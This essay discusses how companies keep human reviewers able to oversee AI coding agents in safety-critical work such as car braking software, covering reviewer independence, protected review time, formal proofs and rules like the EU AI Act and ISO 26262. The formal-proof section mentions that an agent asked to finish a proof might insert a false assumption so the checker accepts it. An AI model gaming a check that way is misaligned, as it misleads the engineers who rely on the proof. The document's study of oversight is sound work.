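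Explanations alone are a weaker remedy. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. An explanation of a mistyped timer meets that condition, but an argument that the hazard list is complete does not. A more promising approach comes from another study it cites, in which a data analysis was broken into goals and assumptions that people could edit, and they became better at checking and steering the results. This could also help reviewers who have not followed the work. In the braking case, the agent would have to list "four zeros mean that the car has stopped" as an assumption, and the reviewer could question it.

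Warnings may work better than the older simulator research suggests. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that people adopted less of an AI's bias when they were warned. Participants classified invented tissue samples for an invented disease. They had only one task, unlike the simulator participants who kept shifting their attention between several, so a warning may help a busy reviewer less.

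People can also learn from a program that checks their decisions after they make them. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), a program reviewed clinicians' decisions during real visits and showed a red alert for serious concerns. Over time, clinicians with the program made fewer of the common mistakes that triggered its first alert. The program itself assessed the visits, so the clinicians may have learned better medicine or just how to avoid its alerts. Those who left the most alerts unresolved got worse again towards the end, perhaps because they had stopped engaging with the program.

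### Separate reviewers and protected time

If two reviewers each find half of the faults and their misses are unrelated, together they find 75%. If both start from the same AI report and overlook the same faults, together they find only 50%. The second reviewer therefore has to work without seeing the first reviewer's findings or the agent's. Tufano's experiment supports this, because developers who started from ChatGPT's review mostly commented on the same code ChatGPT had.

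A second review roughly doubles the reviewing hours, so few companies will want one for every change. Tomašev and colleagues argue for stricter control over actions that are hard to undo. By that standard, a change to released braking software should get two independent reviews, while a change to an internal chart may need none.

Formal independence may not be enough if reviewers are reluctant to disagree. Tomašev and colleagues describe the "authority gradient", a term from aviation for differences in rank or experience that stop people from speaking up. A junior reviewer may not challenge a senior engineer's requirement, or an agent with a reputation for being right. Mitchell and colleagues add that reviewers should not benefit from approving the work, as they would if their bonus depended on the release date.

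None of these measures helps a reviewer who doesn't have enough time. Suppose a reviewer has ten protected hours a week and needs 30 minutes per change, so they can review 20 changes. If agents produce 40, either half of them wait or each gets only 15 minutes. Protecting review time means letting them wait, so the team can merge code only as fast as people can review it. Because this slows the team down, managers are likely to give up this measure first.

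Support for protected time comes mainly from the simulator research, where people became complacent when they had to do several jobs at once. Mitchell and colleagues suggest breaks, shared shifts and an end to targets that reward volume. They also suggest watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same. But better agents would produce the same pattern, so planting errors is the only way to tell whether reviewers are missing more.

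Adding reviewers does not necessarily reduce the workload of the people who make the hardest decisions. Gan and Gan give an example from ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Between 2024 and 2025, submissions rose by 60% and the number of reviewers more than doubled. But the number of area chairs, who reconcile conflicting reviews, rose by only 32%, so their average load rose from 11.6 papers to 14.1. Similarly, a carmaker could double its number of code reviewers and still have one safety engineer approving every release.

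### The case for relying on machines

All of these measures take time, and machines may be able to replace the ability they try to preserve. An automatic test can run on every change, and it doesn't get worse with fatigue or disuse. If a test measures the hold time, people add little by checking for a mistyped timer. A reviewer who spends time looking for such faults has less time to ask about ice.

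Gan and Gan study human skill, but they say their model gives no general reason to maximize the human share of the work. A company may need few people in reserve, or none, if a second checker remains informative when the first one fails, or if the company can safely wait.

Mitchell and colleagues also want machines to check properties that need no judgement. They are less convinced that better-behaved AI will make human oversight unnecessary, because that argument relies on advances nobody has demonstrated. Their objection is fair in 2026, but it is weaker for any particular kind of fault, because a company can measure whether a machine already catches it better than its reviewers do.

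A company that relies on automated checkers has to know when they stop working. Gan and Gan point out that code can compile even when a security scanner has failed to analyse it. A team could then release the code believing that the scanner had found no problems. Gan and Gan recommend retesting the checker regularly, and a company can do this with the same planted errors it uses to test people.

### What a computer-checked proof guarantees

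The strongest machine check is a formal proof. Engineers describe in a precise language how a program behaves and what property it must have. A proof checker such as Lean then verifies each step of the proof, whether a person or an agent wrote it. If the checker accepts the proof, the property holds for every input that the description covers, while tests cover only the cases that somebody ran. Tomašev and colleagues say such work allows "trustless" delegation, because the person who delegates it can rely on the check.

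The guarantee depends on the proof checker being correct and on the description matching the real code and hardware. It also depends on the property. Suppose the braking team proves this one:

*Whenever all four sensors read zero and the driver releases the pedal, the brakes hold for three seconds.*

The proof rules out the thirty-second timer. It also guarantees that the software will hold the brakes when the wheels lock on ice, because the sensors read zero then too, and holding the brakes in that situation is dangerous.

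A better property is that the software never starts a hold while the car is moving. The team cannot prove this from the code alone, because the code knows only the sensor readings. The proof needs an extra assumption, where w₁ to w₄ are the sensor readings and v is the car's speed:

w₁ = w₂ = w₃ = w₄ = 0 ⟹ v = 0

With this line, the checker accepts the proof, although the assumption is false on ice. The checker has no information about roads, so it can confirm only that the conclusion follows from the assumptions. An agent told to complete the proof might add the line itself, so a person has to read the assumptions and judge whether they are true.

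This is still a large improvement for the reviewer, who can examine one questionable line instead of forty files. Formal proof saves the most time on routine steps and makes some steps that require judgement easier to see. But someone first has to think of requiring that the car be stationary, which takes the same kind of thinking as hazard analysis.

After a machine reports a flaw, the software's maintainers still have to confirm it, choose a repair and check that the repair does not break anything else. Agents can help with all of this, but as long as maintainers are responsible for accepting repairs, finding flaws faster may only add to their backlog.

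### What laws and standards demand

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively and stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organizations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Gan and Gan point out that neither article specifies how those people keep their competence once AI does the routine work.

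Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties start on August 2, 2026 for the Act's listed high-risk uses and on August 2, 2027 for AI in certain regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, respectively, so companies need to check which dates apply to them. The two articles would not directly cover the braking change, because cars come under separate EU approval rules and writing code is not one of the listed uses.

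ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles, requires a company to assess whether a malfunctioning tool could introduce an error into the product or fail to detect one, and how confident it is that its process would prevent or catch the malfunction. If confidence is high, the company doesn't need formal evidence that the tool is fit for its purpose, which is called qualification. DO-330, the equivalent standard for aviation software, requires qualification when a tool replaces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output.

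Under either standard, a company could argue that its coding agent needs no qualification because an engineer reviews everything it writes. That argument depends on the reviewer catching the agent's errors. If reviewers catch half of the planted faults, as in the earlier example, high confidence in the review is hard to justify. The standards thus give companies a reason to measure how well reviewers catch errors, although the rules on tools do not require a test of reviewers' unaided ability.

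Siddique argues that qualification under ISO 26262 suits tools that behave predictably but does not account for how an AI's output influences the engineer who reads it. A draft technical specification on AI and functional safety, ISO/IEC TS 22440, has an annex on qualifying AI tools, but Siddique finds the same gap there. Siddique recommends qualifying the whole workflow, including who analyses what and in which order. This seems right, because the same agent can be safe with a reviewer who works independently and unsafe with one who approves its summaries. It would also be harder, since a company would have to repeat the assessment when its people change as well as when its tools change.

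Professional duties make individual engineers responsible for what they sign. The US National Society of Professional Engineers' code of ethics forbids engineers to sign documents on subjects in which they lack competence, or documents not prepared under their direction and control. An engineer who reads only the summary of an analysis that an agent wrote overnight would struggle to meet that standard. But many US states exempt manufacturers' employees from licensing, so the person who approves braking software may never formally sign under this duty.

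### An overseer three years later

Suppose a carmaker names its best braking engineer as overseer in 2026, and she meets every requirement. By 2029 she has approved thousands of changes by agents but has not diagnosed a fault on her own. If each of these rules applied to her job, it would treat her as follows:

| Rule | What it checks | Whether it would reveal a loss of skill |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor operators | Hours in the role every quarter and a test every year | The hours would not, but the test could |
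| Airline pilots' recent experience | A few repetitions every 90 days | Probably not, if approving an agent's change counted |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Competence, training and authority | Only if the company chose to retest her |
| Tool rules in ISO 26262 and DO-330 | The tool and the checks around it | Only if the company measured how well her reviews work |
| Duty not to sign without competence | Her own judgement of her competence | Only if she noticed the loss |

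The reactor rules come closest to ensuring that people stay competent. Gan and Gan suggest borrowing three parts: a minimum amount of unaided checking, a regular unaided test on cases with known answers, and a supervised return for anyone who falls below the minimum. They would base the minimum on the share of errors people must be able to catch rather than on hours. No engineering company appears to have tested this combination.

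The braking engineer, for example, could analyse one change a week without an agent and take a planted-error test every year. The test should include faulty requirements as well as faulty code. If she and her colleagues still catch as many errors after two years, the company could reduce the unaided work and keep the test.
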